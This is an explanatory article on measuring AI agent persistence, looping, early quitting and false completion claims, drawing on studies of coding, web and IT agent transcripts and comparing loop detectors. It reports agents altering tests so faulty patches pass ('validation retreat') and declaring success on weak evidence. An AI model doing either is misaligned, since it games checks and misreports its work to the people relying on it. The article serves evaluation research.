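# Telling productive persistence from looping, early quitting and false completion in AI agent transcripts

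## Agents, transcripts and the problem of counting retries

An AI agent is a language model that acts in an environment through tools. The model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing the next action. People use agents to repair software, run experiments and operate websites. Any job of this kind involves obstacles, such as a failed test, a missing file or a command that never returns. The agent may then try something new, repeat what just failed, stop, or falsely report success. Researchers want to use the transcript, the written record of a run, to tell these responses apart. Counting steps or retries, the obvious method, works badly.

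Suppose a coding agent has to fix a bug in Django, a Python framework for building websites. The function floatformat, which rounds numbers for display, is dropping digits from Decimal numbers (Python's type for exact decimal arithmetic). The model can only produce text, so the software around it, called the harness, sends it the bug report and a list of tools, runs the commands it writes, returns the output, and ends the run. Papers also call the harness a scaffold or a framework. Harnesses differ widely in how much instruction they give the model. SWE-agent uses about 350 characters (find the relevant code, write a script that reproduces the error, edit, rerun the script, think about edge cases), while OpenHands uses 5,602 (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026, *Beyond Resolution Rates*).

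The full record of the run is the transcript, or in many papers the trajectory. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, define it as a sequence of triples:

T = [(t₁, a₁, r₁), (t₂, a₂, r₂), …, (tₙ, aₙ, rₙ)]

Here t is a thought (the reasoning the model writes down), a is an action and r is the result the environment returns. In the Django case, t₁ might be a guess that the function converts the number to a less exact type too early, a₁ a command that opens the file, and r₁ the text of the file. The step count is n.

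Every run also has a budget, which limits its steps, tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), time or money. Bouzenia and Pradel studied one agent capped at 40 steps and another capped at 100. Anyone reading a transcript needs to know the cap, because if a run stops at step 40 of 40, the cap ended it, and stopping there isn't evidence that the agent gave up.

After the run, a grader decides whether the work is done. For a bug like this one, the grader is usually a set of tests that the agent has not seen, some of which fail on the broken code and should pass on the repaired code. Some evaluations are stricter. For one agent, Bouzenia and Pradel counted a repair as a success only if it passed the tests and a human inspection found it equivalent to the developers' patch. In either case, neither the agent's opinion of its work nor the tests it wrote for itself affect the result.

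### Two runs of the same length

The floatformat bug is django-15863 in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. The correct fix changes one line. In a study of 9,374 transcripts, Mehtiyev and Assunção compared two runs on this task, both using the SWE-agent harness. The run with Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 actions, and the run with OpenAI's much older GPT-4 took 36.

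The Claude run browsed the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit, checked it several times and submitted. The edit had no syntax errors and solved the task. The GPT-4 run also found the right file, but it edited the file repeatedly, produced 28 syntax errors (malformed code that Python cannot read), never ran the project's test suite and failed the task. If each error came from a separate edit, as the study's step-by-step coding of the transcripts implies, more than three-quarters of the 36 actions were broken edits.

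Step count is no use for measuring persistence, because it counts reading, editing, checking and flailing alike. The two runs are within one action of each other, but a good part of the Claude run's total is checking it did after the repair was in place.

Counting retries looks more promising, since a retry at least involves a failure and a decision to go on, but the count has at least three flaws. Here, an attempt is a stretch of consecutive steps that tries one way of reaching a goal or subgoal, and a retry is any attempt made after an earlier attempt at the same goal or subgoal has failed. By this definition, the Claude run has no retries at the repair and the GPT-4 run has a great many, so GPT-4 comes out as far more persistent, which in a sense it was.

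A retry can only follow a failure, so the count depends on how often the agent fails. Claude's count of zero doesn't show what it would have done if its edit had broken something. An agent that gave up immediately after one error would also score zero, so the count doesn't distinguish quitting early from having nothing to retry.

The count also depends on where the reader draws the line between attempts. If the subgoal is getting the file to parse, nearly every one of GPT-4's 28 errors leads to a retry. But if the goal is repairing floatformat, and the edits all carried the same idea with different typing mistakes, the run might contain one long attempt and no retries. Both readings fit the definition, so a published retry count is close to meaningless without a stated unit.

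The worst fault of a retry count is probably that it leaves out how the agent used each failure in its next attempt. A syntax error shows that the code is malformed but not whether the idea behind the edit is right. Since the GPT-4 run never reached the test suite, its 28 failures provided almost no information about the bug.

A second pair makes this last point better, because both agents in it struggled. On astropy-13579, a bug in an astronomy library, two runs took 32 steps each. The model Kimi-K2, in a harness called CodeSweep, read the code first, then went through a stretch in which patch after patch failed, and eventually got a test to pass. GPT-4 in SWE-agent began patching on its first step, fell into a cycle of patches and runtime errors, and did not get out. Someone who counted retries in the middle of the two struggles would have had no way of knowing which was about to end. (The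 harness differs as well as the model here, so the pair is poor evidence about what caused the difference. It is good evidence about counting.)

These examples don't show how GPT-4 or Claude usually behaves. Mehtiyev and Assunção picked them to illustrate a contrast and had only one run per agent and task, and the same model can do differently on a second try. Across all the tasks, GPT-4 solved 22.6% and Claude 4 Sonnet solved 66.6%, both using SWE-agent, so the outcome on django-15863 is at least consistent with the overall results.

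### What the measure is for

The most practical reason to want a better measure is to diagnose failed runs. Benchmarks record them all simply as failures, although they need different fixes. If the agent was repeating itself, a larger budget would produce more repetition, and the developer should look at how the model uses error messages. If it stopped with a promising approach still to try, more budget or a different instruction might have been enough. If it reported success with a broken patch, the problem is how it checks its work.

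Wasted computing is another reason. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, 12.4% of all computing went to 55 tasks that no agent solved. The total waste was higher, because failed runs on the other tasks also produced nothing. But 12.4% is too high an estimate of the possible savings, because nobody could have known in advance which tasks would go unsolved, and a rule that stops hopeless runs will also stop some slow ones that would have succeeded. How useful such a rule is depends on how early someone can tell the two kinds of run apart.

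Researchers would also like to compare how strongly different models pursue goals, but success rates reflect both effort and skill. A weak model that never gives up and a strong model that gives up easily could solve the same share of tasks. They would behave quite differently in deployment, particularly where the obstacle is a missing permission and the right response is to stop. Retry counts also mix effort with skill, since weaker models fail more and so have more occasions to retry.

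### Two older versions of the distinction

Philosophers of biology faced a version of this problem in the mid-twentieth century, when they tried to say what makes behaviour goal-directed without assuming that a tadpole or a thermostat has intentions. R. B. Braithwaite's presidential address *Teleological Explanation* (1947) supplied the idea of plasticity, on which Kodaj's *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology* still builds. According to Okasha's *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), Nagel's *Goal-Directed Processes in Biology* (1977) also required persistence. A system is persistent if it stays on course by compensating for disturbances. It is plastic if it can reach the goal by several routes and from several starting points. Nagel's example was the water content of human blood, which the body holds near 90%. The kidneys remove water, the muscles release water into the blood, and both rates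 change when the person drinks or sweats.

Nagel wanted observable signs of goal-directedness, partly because nobody can observe the inner program that controls an organism. Okasha objects that this confuses what makes a process goal-directed with how anyone can tell that it is. The objection seems right, but it matters little to someone reading a transcript, who is asking how to tell.

In practice, an animal can show persistence without plasticity. *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* (Russell, 2018), an abridged chapter from a 1945 book by the marine biologist E. S. Russell, describes a pair of sparrows that built a nest in his roof gutter and rebuilt it in the same place each time it was gone. Russell calls this sort of persistence "stereotyped and unintelligent" and contrasts it with how the single-celled animal Stentor responds to a stream of irritating particles. Stentor first bends away.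 If that fails after some repetition, it reverses the current that draws the particles in. It then contracts into its tube repeatedly, for longer each time, and finally breaks loose and swims off. A retry count would show persistence in both cases but would mostly leave out the plasticity that only Stentor shows.

Even together, the two signs don't establish that a system is pursuing a goal. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau gives the example of a marble in a bowl, which returns to the bottom from any direction and after any push, though nobody thinks it is pursuing anything. Nagel had tried to exclude such cases by also requiring that the variables governing the system be independent of one another, but Bedau finds counterexamples to each of several readings of that condition. For agents, the task and the grader fix the goal from outside, which removes part of the difficulty.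 Part remains because a harness that automatically restarts the model after every failure will produce runs that always come back to the task, much as the sides of the bowl return the marble, and the persistence in those runs comes from the harness.

Education researchers drew the same distinction using student logs. Beck and Gong (2013), in *Wheel-Spinning*, named unproductive persistence after a car stuck in mud. Kai, Heffernan and colleagues report in *Decision tree modeling of wheel-spinning and productive persistence in Skill Builders* that Beck and Gong classed a student as wheel-spinning after ten practice opportunities at a skill without mastering it. About 38% of students met that definition.

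Kai and colleagues thought that the rule swept up too many students who were merely slow. They used a year of logs from ASSISTments, an online mathematics tutor, where a student masters a skill by answering three problems in a row correctly and later takes a one-question test of whether the skill has stuck. They called a student persistent on a problem set after ten or more problems. A persistent student who then got three in a row and passed the later test was productively persistent; one who never got three in a row, or did and failed the test, was wheel-spinning. Of 8,948 persistent cases, 2,093 were productive and 6,855 were wheel-spinning. So a rule that treats every student who reaches ten problems as stuck would misjudge nearly a quarter of them. (The paper also says that Beck and Gong's rule would flag 46.9% of the 75,481 cases with test data, which does not square with its statement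 that only 8,948 of those cases reached ten problems.)

They then tried to predict from the first ten problems which kind of persistence a student was showing. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their best single feature, the variation in the time between problems, scored about 0.55. A decision tree that combined 15 features, including hint requests and timing, scored 0.684. These results are modest, but they suggest that no single number from a log is enough to identify the kind of persistence, and that combinations of numbers may do somewhat better.

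Kai and colleagues define productive persistence by outcome, so a student who worked sensibly on a skill but never quite mastered it counts as wheel-spinning. This definition should not carry over to agents. It would make productive persistence mean the same thing as success, which doesn't need a new measure. An agent that responded well to every failure and got most of the way through a task before running out of budget would also count as wheel-spinning.

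### The four behaviours

A more recent philosophical account, by Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, makes room for stopping too. On their view goal-directed behaviour can properly end by recognising success, by persisting in a way that stays sensitive to the goal, or by "coherent abandonment". An agent that ends an unsolved run, and says so, because going on is impossible, forbidden or not worth its cost has made a justified stop, and a scoring scheme should not mark it down for that. The behaviours to tell apart are these:

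- Productive persistence is continued pursuit of an unmet goal in which retries respond to what earlier failures showed and move the work forward.
- Looping is a series of retries that brings neither new information, nor a changed assumption, nor progress.
- Premature quitting is ending an unsolved run although continuing had a worthwhile chance of success.
- A false completion claim is a statement that the task is done when the grader shows that it is not.

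## What failure studies have counted

Several research groups have read failed transcripts and counted how often agents repeat themselves, quit early or submit unchecked work. Their counts are the best available evidence of how common the four behaviours are, but they are hard to compare because each group defined its categories differently. Agents also fail mostly on hard tasks, so a habit common in failed runs may only reflect how agents behave on hard tasks.

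### Repetition and abandonment in two generations of models

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, compared the failures of an older agent with those of a newer one in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). METR gave exactly one label to each of 31 failed runs by GPT-4 1106, which OpenAI released in November 2023, and 32 by OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024.

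| Type of failure | GPT-4 1106 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition of failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Premature abandonment | 8 | 16 |
| Incorrect reasoning or arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Anything else | 1 | 1 |

METR counts an agent as repeating failed actions if it keeps doing something that makes no progress, such as running a command that leads to an error, and tries no other approach. Premature abandonment includes both stopping midway with a nonsensical answer and submitting a solution without checking that it is correct. Often the agent submitted before looking at all the code or information it needed. Poor planning means an unworkable plan or the wrong tools for it, and incorrect reasoning means a mistake in arithmetic or logic at a crucial step.

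Repetition fell from 39% of failures to 6%, while abandonment rose from 26% to 50%. The samples are small, but the fall in repetition is probably too large to put down to luck. If the two agents' failures had really involved repetition equally often, a gap this wide would appear in about one pair of samples in 400. For abandonment the figure is about one in 14, so chance remains a live explanation. (Both figures come from applying Fisher's exact test to the counts.)

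Since every failure has one label, a sharp fall in one label's share pushes the others up even if nothing else about the agent has changed. Without the repetition cases, abandonment accounts for 8 of GPT-4's 19 remaining failures (42%) and 16 of o1's 30 (53%), a much smaller rise than when they are included.

Kwa and colleagues add that o1's failures came from more challenging tasks. On HCAST, their main set of longer software tasks, GPT-4 1106 averaged a 30% success rate and o1 averaged 54%, so many of the tasks that GPT-4 failed contributed no failures to o1's sample. An agent may have more reason to abandon a harder task, so the comparison can't show that o1 would quit sooner than GPT-4 on the same task.

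The harness changed as well. GPT-4 1106 ran in a simple harness, writing one command at a time. METR ran o1 in a harness called Triframe, because o1 had seemed to struggle with using tools and responding to feedback. At each step in Triframe, the model writes a plan, three commands based on the plan and three not based on it. The model then scores all six, and the harness runs the highest-scoring one. Asking for alternatives at every step is a fairly direct way to reduce repetition, so the harness may account for part of the fall from 12 to 2. Harnesses could make a large difference to models of that period. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33.6% of tasks in SWE-agent and 53.0% in OpenHands.

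Two other METR transcripts, both from the simple harness and on the same Python debugging task, suggest that the models improved too. GPT-4 Turbo misplaced a backslash in a file, tried many times to fix it and gave up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added code in the wrong place, and its first several attempts to patch the file produced indentation errors and duplicated methods. It then rewrote the whole file, which worked.

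All of these models are now old. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) gives a newer count, covering 102 failed runs by GPT 5.5 on web tasks with a limit of 25 steps. Some form of repetition was the primary cause of 44 failures (43%), compared with 13 for premature answers. The largest category was scrolling back and forth ("scroll oscillation"), with 32 runs. The other repetitive failures were 7 runs that repeated an exact action, 3 that repeated searches and 2 that looped through navigation.

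So agents still repeat themselves, even though models have improved. But these figures don't show that GPT 5.5 loops more than o1 did, because an agent has different opportunities to repeat itself when browsing than when programming. A failed command usually returns an error message, while scrolling past the wrong part of a page returns only more of the page, which may give the agent less reason to change course.

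### Repetition in runs that succeed

A count of failed runs alone cannot show whether repetition is more common in failure than in success, because that comparison requires labelling successful runs too. Bouzenia and Pradel labelled 120 runs, about a quarter of them successful, with 40 from each of three repair agents: RepairAgent, AutoCodeRover and OpenHands. They labelled about 14,000 pairs of thoughts, actions and results by how one related to the next, and called two consecutive actions a repetition if the agent repeated the first without changing it.

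All three agents repeated themselves more in failed runs. Repetitions made up 11.3% of RepairAgent's action pairs in failed runs and 5.3% in successful ones. For AutoCodeRover the figures were 7.3% and 0%, and for OpenHands they were 1.3% and 0.5%.

Bouzenia and Pradel also recorded how often a result had little or no effect on the agent's next action. For RepairAgent, this happened in 6.5% of cases in failed runs and 0.9% in successful ones. The gap was smaller for OpenHands (5.3% and 2.7%) and AutoCodeRover (27.2% and 21.7%). Of the two measures, this one better reflects whether an agent learns from failure, because an agent can change its command every time and still ignore the previous result.

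Each agent had only about ten successful runs, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The repetition measure also compares each action only with the one immediately before it, so it would count no repetition if an agent alternated between two useless actions. Scroll oscillation, the most common failure in the GPT 5.5 runs, is this kind of behaviour.

Repetition was normal in IT operations tasks. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) covers 310 runs on IT-Bench, a benchmark in which agents diagnose faults such as outages in cloud software. The runs were labelled with MAST (the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy), a list of 14 failure patterns that researchers derived from more than 1,600 transcripts. One pattern, step repetition, appeared in over 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs. Gemini-3-Flash repeated steps less in its failed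 runs than in its successful ones.

An agent may query the same metric several times to see whether a service is recovering, and each query can return something new because the environment changes. The 90% figure also overstates repetition because it counts any run in which the pattern appears even once, and a long run has many chances to include a repeated step.

Other patterns were more strongly associated with failure. In Gemini-3-Flash's runs, incorrect verification, which means declaring success on poor evidence, was 52% more common in failures than in successes. In Kimi-K2's failures, premature termination was up 46% and not recognising when to stop was up 43%, though Sebin and colleagues don't say whether these are percentages or percentage points. They call incorrect verification fatal in one passage and recoverable in another. Its link with failure may also be partly circular, since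 a reader who knows an answer was wrong is more likely to find fault with how the agent checked it.

Kimi-K2 also drifted off the task in roughly a quarter of its failed runs. After a minor tool error, it often stopped working on the outage and began debugging its own investigation scripts. A retry count would badly misrepresent these runs, because an agent judged only by its work on the scripts might look persistent and even productive.

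### Cognitive deadlocks in bug repair

*An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives repetition a prominent place in its account of failure. The researchers sampled 150 SWE-bench Verified tasks on which at least one of three tools had failed. All three tools used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenHands and Tools + Claude are agents, while Agentless works through a fixed series of stages. The researchers sorted the 342 failures in the sample into 25 subcategories.

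Three of the subcategories describe retries that go wrong. In non-progressive iteration, the tool edits the same code repeatedly and produces nearly identical patches. In blind strategy switching, it drops an approach after a failed attempt and jumps to an unrelated one. In validation retreat, it alters the test so that its faulty patch will pass. On one Django task, the tool did this after its patch failed and argued that the altered test would better match how people use Django.

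About half of the agents' failed tasks (49.1% for OpenHands, 51.7% for Tools + Claude) contained an error in the stage where an agent tests and revises its patch. The share rose with task difficulty. For OpenHands, it went from 27% on tasks that human annotators expected to take under 15 minutes to 64% on tasks expected to take an hour or more.

Liu and colleagues call it a "cognitive deadlock" when an agent sticks with a failing strategy and cannot correct itself. They attribute about 65% of failures to flawed reasoning, which can lead to deadlock. That figure also includes mistakes such as editing the wrong file because its contents matched a word in the bug report, so it is not a rate of looping.

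To test whether outside advice could break deadlocks, they added a second agent that reviewed the first one's plans and progress. The pair solved 24 of 108 tasks that OpenHands had failed. This is limited evidence that advice breaks deadlocks. The most common error the reviewer corrected in the testing stage was misreading test output (6 of the 24 cases), which is a different problem from being stuck. OpenHands would also probably have solved a few of the 108 tasks on a second try without help, since it had tried each only once.

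The comparison they offer instead is puzzling. OpenHands with the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet, working alone, solved only 7 of the 108 tasks. Yet in Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, OpenHands solved 70.4% of the full 500 tasks with Claude 4 Sonnet and 53.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the stronger model must have solved at least 87 (37%) of the 235 tasks the weaker one failed. Solving 7 of 108 is so far below that rate that the two sets of runs must have differed in some way, perhaps in their step limits.

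### How far to trust the labels

Liu and colleagues spent about 720 hours labelling their cases, including a pilot. Two people read every case independently, and a senior researcher settled the few disagreements that remained after discussion. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa was between 0.72 and 0.77, both for the type of failure and for the step at which the decisive failure emerged. Most researchers would call that substantial agreement, though the two experienced programmers still read a fair number of cases differently.

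Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, used a language model for most of the transcript reading. Their benchmark, HORIZON, includes web, operating-system, database and robotics tasks, and they collected more than 3,100 runs by agents using versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4. The judge model could assign a failed run to more than one of seven categories. Four categories made up 72.5% of the labels: environment problems, misread instructions, planning errors and accumulated earlier errors. The rest were false assumptions, forgotten constraints and memory limits. The paper gives 3,100 as the number of runs in most places but as the number of failures in its chart of categories. Both cannot be right, because some runs succeeded.

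Wang and colleagues checked the labels on 40 failed runs. Two experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.61, while the judge agreed with one human annotator at 0.84. The judge may apply the categories the way that annotator does, so the higher agreement is little evidence that the categories are clear. The lower agreement between the experts suggests that a different expert would have disagreed with the judge more often. Forty runs are also weak evidence that the labels on thousands are reliable.

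Some failures may have no clear label. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, built a monitor that tries to predict failure during a run, and had AI agents review 500 failed runs. The reviewers assigned 224 to a named category, put 129 under "other" and could not assess 147, which left more than half without a named category. Studies that report a label for nearly every run may have had better categories, or they may have put doubtful cases in the nearest one.

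### One behaviour under several names

If an agent writes a patch and submits it without running any tests, METR would count this as premature abandonment. Bouzenia and Pradel list it as ending a task without proper test validation, and under MAST it looks most like incorrect verification. If the agent had run a test but mistaken a failure for a pass, Liu and colleagues would classify the run as misread output, though they note that such misreadings lead to premature submission. The table gives the nearest category in each scheme for this behaviour and two related ones.

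| Scheme | Repeats a failed action | Submits without proper checking | Stops with work unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | Repeating failed actions | Premature abandonment | Premature abandonment |
| Liu and colleagues | Non-progressive iteration | Insufficient verification or misread output | Incomplete repair |
| Bouzenia and Pradel | Repeated identical actions | Termination without test validation | None |
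| MAST, as Sebin and colleagues use it | Step repetition | Incorrect verification | Premature termination |
| Wang and colleagues | Accumulation of earlier errors | None | None |

METR's 50% abandonment figure for o1 therefore can't be meaningfully compared or averaged with the 13% of GPT 5.5 failures that *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* lists as premature answers. The web study counts unsupported guesses (3 runs) and incomplete forms or edits (8 runs) separately, but METR might have called some or all of these abandonment. Adding the guesses raises the web figure to 16%, and adding the incomplete forms and edits as well raises it to 24%.

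Wang and colleagues have no category for quitting, so their results cannot show how common it was. They also split repetition across categories by cause. An agent that repeatedly clicks an unresponsive web element falls under accumulated errors, while a robot that keeps dropping a block because it has not looked at the scene again falls under environment problems.

*AgentAtlas* (2026) puts "looping or over-action" in one category, which it describes as continuing past a reasonable stopping point. This label would cover both an agent stuck on an error and an agent that keeps tinkering after finishing the job, although the two need different remedies.

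The scheme comes largely from *AgentRx* (2026), which defines a failure as any point where the agent did not make progress toward a correct outcome. By this definition, a persistent agent would fail several times on its way to a solution. *AgentRx* therefore has annotators look for the critical failure, which is the earliest unrecovered failure in the causal chain.

Some schemes classify failures by score instead of by reading the transcript. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark of phone tasks with a 50-step limit, a failed run that ends early is a "premature stop" if it scored at least 0.67 on the task's rubric and "gave up" if it scored less. One GPT-5.4 run was a premature stop, with a score of 0.80, because the agent reported a taxi fare correctly but stopped after 8 steps without pressing the final request button. Anthropic's Opus "gave up" on planning a game day after 44 steps, with a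 score of 0.65. Neither label depends on whether the agent said it had finished, so they can't separate premature quitting from false completion claims. *iOSWorld* also does not divide its leading models' 50-step runs into loops and continued effort, because its automatic loop detector flagged too much harmless scrolling.

A single transcript can also fit several categories. In one customer-support run that Huang and colleagues describe, the agent had to restore picture messaging on a phone. It called a tool that was unavailable, repeated repairs without changing the phone's network mode, which was stuck on 2G, and handed the case over unresolved. The agent repeated itself, missed a necessary check and then stopped. (On the same task, a successful run started in the same way but went on to check the network mode.)

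METR's readers would have had to choose one label for this run. Sebin and colleagues allowed several labels per run and found an average of 2.6 failure patterns per failed Gemini-3-Flash run and 5.3 per failed run by GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available OpenAI model. If other agents' failures are similar, giving each run only one label leaves out well over half of the failure patterns a reader could have recorded.

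### Why failed runs look longer

Even within one study that uses one set of labels, task difficulty can make comparisons misleading, and the best-documented case is run length. Liu and colleagues found that OpenHands reached 80% of its successes within 25 rounds but needed 54 rounds to cover 80% of its failures. In Bouzenia and Pradel's sample, RepairAgent averaged 22 steps when it succeeded and 40, its limit, when it failed. Majgaonkar and colleagues, whose results Mehtiyev and Assunção cite, found failed runs 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones. Task difficulty may explain some of these differences, so length alone doesn't show that a run is going badly and should be stopped, though Liu and colleagues conclude that continuing brings sharply diminishing returns.

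Hard tasks make runs both longer and more likely to fail. Suppose an agent tries ten easy tasks and ten hard ones. It solves nine of the easy tasks in 20 steps each and fails the other after 18. It solves two of the hard tasks in 60 steps each and fails the other eight after 55 each. On both kinds of task, its successful runs are longer than its failed ones. But across all twenty tasks, its successes average 27 steps and its failures 51, because most of the successes are on easy tasks and most of the failures are on hard ones.

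Mehtiyev and Assunção could look for this effect because almost all of their 19 agents had tried all 500 tasks. They first compared each agent's failed runs with its own successful runs. The failures were longer for all 19 agents, by 14.0% (OpenHands with GPT-5) to 111.9% (SWE-agent with a 32-billion-parameter model). Cliff's delta ranged from 0.17 to 0.57. This is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run is longer than a randomly chosen successful one, minus the chance that it is shorter. But every agent also took more steps on tasks that fewer agents solved, so this comparison mixes the effect of failing with the effect of task difficulty.

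They then held the task fixed. On 55 tasks every agent failed and on 29 every agent succeeded, which left 416 tasks with both outcomes. For each task t, they calculated

Δ(t) = (mean steps of the runs that failed t) − (mean steps of the runs that solved t).

Δ was negative on 263 of the 416 tasks (63%), so failure usually went with shorter runs. Successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6, or 10% fewer. The gap is modest but very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 1.9 × 10⁻⁹), and it is in the opposite direction from the one found in the comparison within agents.

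This doesn't establish that continuing helps an agent succeed. The runs that solve a given task come disproportionately from strong agents, and if strong agents work more thoroughly on everything, their runs will be longer whether or not the extra steps contributed. Comparing runs on the same task controls for difficulty but not for differences between agents, and comparing runs by the same agent has the opposite problem. To control for both, a study would need many runs by the same agent on the same task, some successful and some not. Mehtiyev and Assunção had one run for each pair of agent and task. Their result undermines length as a sign of failure, but it doesn't show whether another ten steps would help a particular agent.

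Researchers can't easily avoid the problem by sorting tasks into easy and hard beforehand. Twelve of the 55 unsolved tasks needed changes to ten lines or fewer in a single file. Human annotators had estimated that four would take under 15 minutes and that none would take more than an hour. The best agent found the right file in all twelve tasks, but in ten it made its repair at the wrong level of the program.

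One of those bugs was in the plotting library Matplotlib. On some screens, a figure's resolution doubled each time a user saved and reloaded it. The correct repair changes three lines so that the program saves the original resolution. The best agent spent 61 steps trying to prevent the doubling itself and edited four display files. Neither the size of the correct patch nor the human estimate of under 15 minutes predicted this difficulty. On another of the twelve, the agent found the correct fix and then abandoned it, so changing strategy can also cause an agent to fail a task.

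Wang and colleagues propose measuring a task's length by the fewest useful actions an ideal agent would need. A simple task still counts as short even if an agent takes 50 actions because it keeps failing. This is useful because it separates the task's length from the agent's wasted effort, but it would probably miss the difficulty of the Matplotlib bug, which an ideal agent could fix in a few actions.

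Task difficulty also confounds the counts of behaviour. OpenHands' errors in testing and revising became much more common as tasks got harder, so an agent that fails only on hard tasks will appear more prone to them than one that fails on everything. METR's comparison of GPT-4 with o1 has this weakness. A fairer comparison would label only the runs on tasks that both agents failed.

### What did separate success from failure

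Mehtiyev and Assunção found that success rates across the 19 agents correlated with how the agents spent their steps. Agents that made their first edit later tended to solve more tasks (a correlation of 0.68 on a scale from −1 to 1). Agents that spent more of their first ten steps editing tended to solve fewer (−0.78). The share of the whole run spent on testing and other checks had a weaker positive correlation with success (0.50).

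One exception is Trae, a harness running a model called Doubao, which used 0.1% of its steps for checking and still solved 78.5% of the tasks. At the other end of the range, Sonar with Claude Opus 4.5 used 39.3% of its steps for checking and solved 79.2%. A model that usually writes a correct patch the first time may need little checking, so a low share of checking steps doesn't prove carelessness.

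These correlations compare agents, and better models may have better habits without succeeding because of them. Mehtiyev and Assunção suggest that a monitor could watch the first ten steps and flag runs that begin editing too soon. Their data make this less promising, because each agent followed much the same routine whether the correct patch was large or small. Claude 3 Opus began editing immediately on every task, so a monitor would flag all of its runs and could not distinguish the 15.1% that succeeded from the rest.

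## When repetition is a loop

An agent that runs the same command ten times may be stuck, or it may be waiting for a job to finish. A definition of looping has to separate the two, so it can't depend only on how alike the actions look. To make the earlier definition of a loop exact, call a retry empty if all of these hold:

- Its results tell the agent nothing relevant that the transcript did not already contain.
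- It depends on the same assumptions as an attempt that has already failed.
- The grader would confirm no more of the goal as done after it than before it.

A loop is two or more empty retries in a row. Applying this definition takes judgement, so automatic detectors use computable proxies, most of which measure whether the agent's actions resemble one another.

### Six detectors and one short run

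Suppose an agent has to raise a timeout from 30 to 60 in a settings file. Its editing tool replaces one exact piece of text with another and fails if the old text isn't there. The file contains "timeout: 30", with a colon, but the agent assumes an equals sign. It takes eleven steps, and every edit fails with the same message, "text not found":

E E E′ V E V E V X Y Z

E is a call that tries to replace "timeout = 30", and E′ is the same call with its arguments in a different order. V displays the file. X, Y and Z try the replacement with different spacing, using "timeout=30", "timeout =30" and "timeout= 30".

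If each V belongs to the same attempt as the edit after it, the run has eight attempts, seven of them retries. The retry at steps 4 and 5 brought new information, because the file's text, including the colon, was now in the transcript, though the agent didn't use it. The other six retries brought none, so the run contains two loops, one at steps 2 and 3 and one from step 6 to the end.

The simplest detector flags any action that the agent issues three times in a row with identical wording. A slightly better one normalizes the calls before comparing them. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) parses each call and sorts its arguments by name, so that a different order or a stray space between arguments doesn't make a repeated call look new. The normalization has to leave text inside quotation marks unchanged, because changing only the indentation can fix a bug in Python.

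Neither of these detectors can find an agent that alternates between two actions, as in ABABABAB, where no two neighbouring actions match. A pair detector looks for the same two actions in the same order, several times in a row. Retries must also be counted differently for this pattern. AAAAAA is six attempts, and so five retries, but if A and B together make up one attempt, the eight actions in ABABABAB are four attempts and only three retries.

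Longer cycles need a looser rule. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) applies one to an agent that operates a desktop computer through screenshots. The rule flags a run if some sequence of three actions recurs at least three times, the recurrences span more than 40 steps, and at most 8 of the last 20 actions are new. The last condition should avoid flagging an agent that keeps returning to a routine while also doing new things.

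The most detailed detectors turn the transcript into a graph. In *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) make each distinct action a node and draw an arrow from each action to the next, so an arrow back to an existing node marks a repeat. They count the repeats and measure how many actions come between one use of an action and the next. They call the number of repeats the loop count, but it includes harmless repeats, which aren't loops in the sense defined above.

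Their graph also records whether each action succeeded and which phase it belongs to (finding the bug, editing the code or checking the result). A return to an earlier phase is a backtrack. They attribute a backtrack to faulty reasoning or tool use if the last action before it failed, and treat it as normal work if that action succeeded. They also search for named patterns, such as the unresolved retry, which is several failed edits in a row to the same file with no later success.

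The table applies these rules to the eleven steps, with a threshold of three wherever a rule leaves the number open.

| Detector | Steps flagged | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Same words three times running | None | E′ breaks the run after two |
| Same call three times running, arguments sorted | 1–3 | E′ now matches E |
| Same pair three times running, arguments sorted | 3–8 | E V occurs three times |
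| Three-action sequence with novelty threshold | None | The run is shorter than 40 steps |
| Backtrack after a failed edit | 4, 6 and 8 | Each V follows a failed E |
| Unresolved retry | 1–3 and 9–11 | Three failed edits in a row to one file |

Every rule that compares wording misses steps 9 to 11, because each edit is new text. The unresolved-retry rule flags them because it uses the outcome and the file instead. However, it would also flag three sensible guesses at the contents of a file the agent could not open, and it can't be applied until the run ends, because a later success cancels the flag. The backtrack rule treats step 4 like steps 6 and 8, although step 4, where the agent looked at the file after a failed edit, was the most useful thing it did.

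### How the detectors do on real runs

*iOSWorld* used a version of the simplest rule on its phone tasks, flagging three or more nearly identical actions in a row. The rule flagged 60 of 119 failed runs by Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, a small open model, and *iOSWorld* describes it as reliable for this model because the loops are so blatant. In one run, the agent had to set an alarm for 6:45. It reached the right screen by step 5, then made the same downward swipe on the time picker 38 times in a row without ever setting the time.

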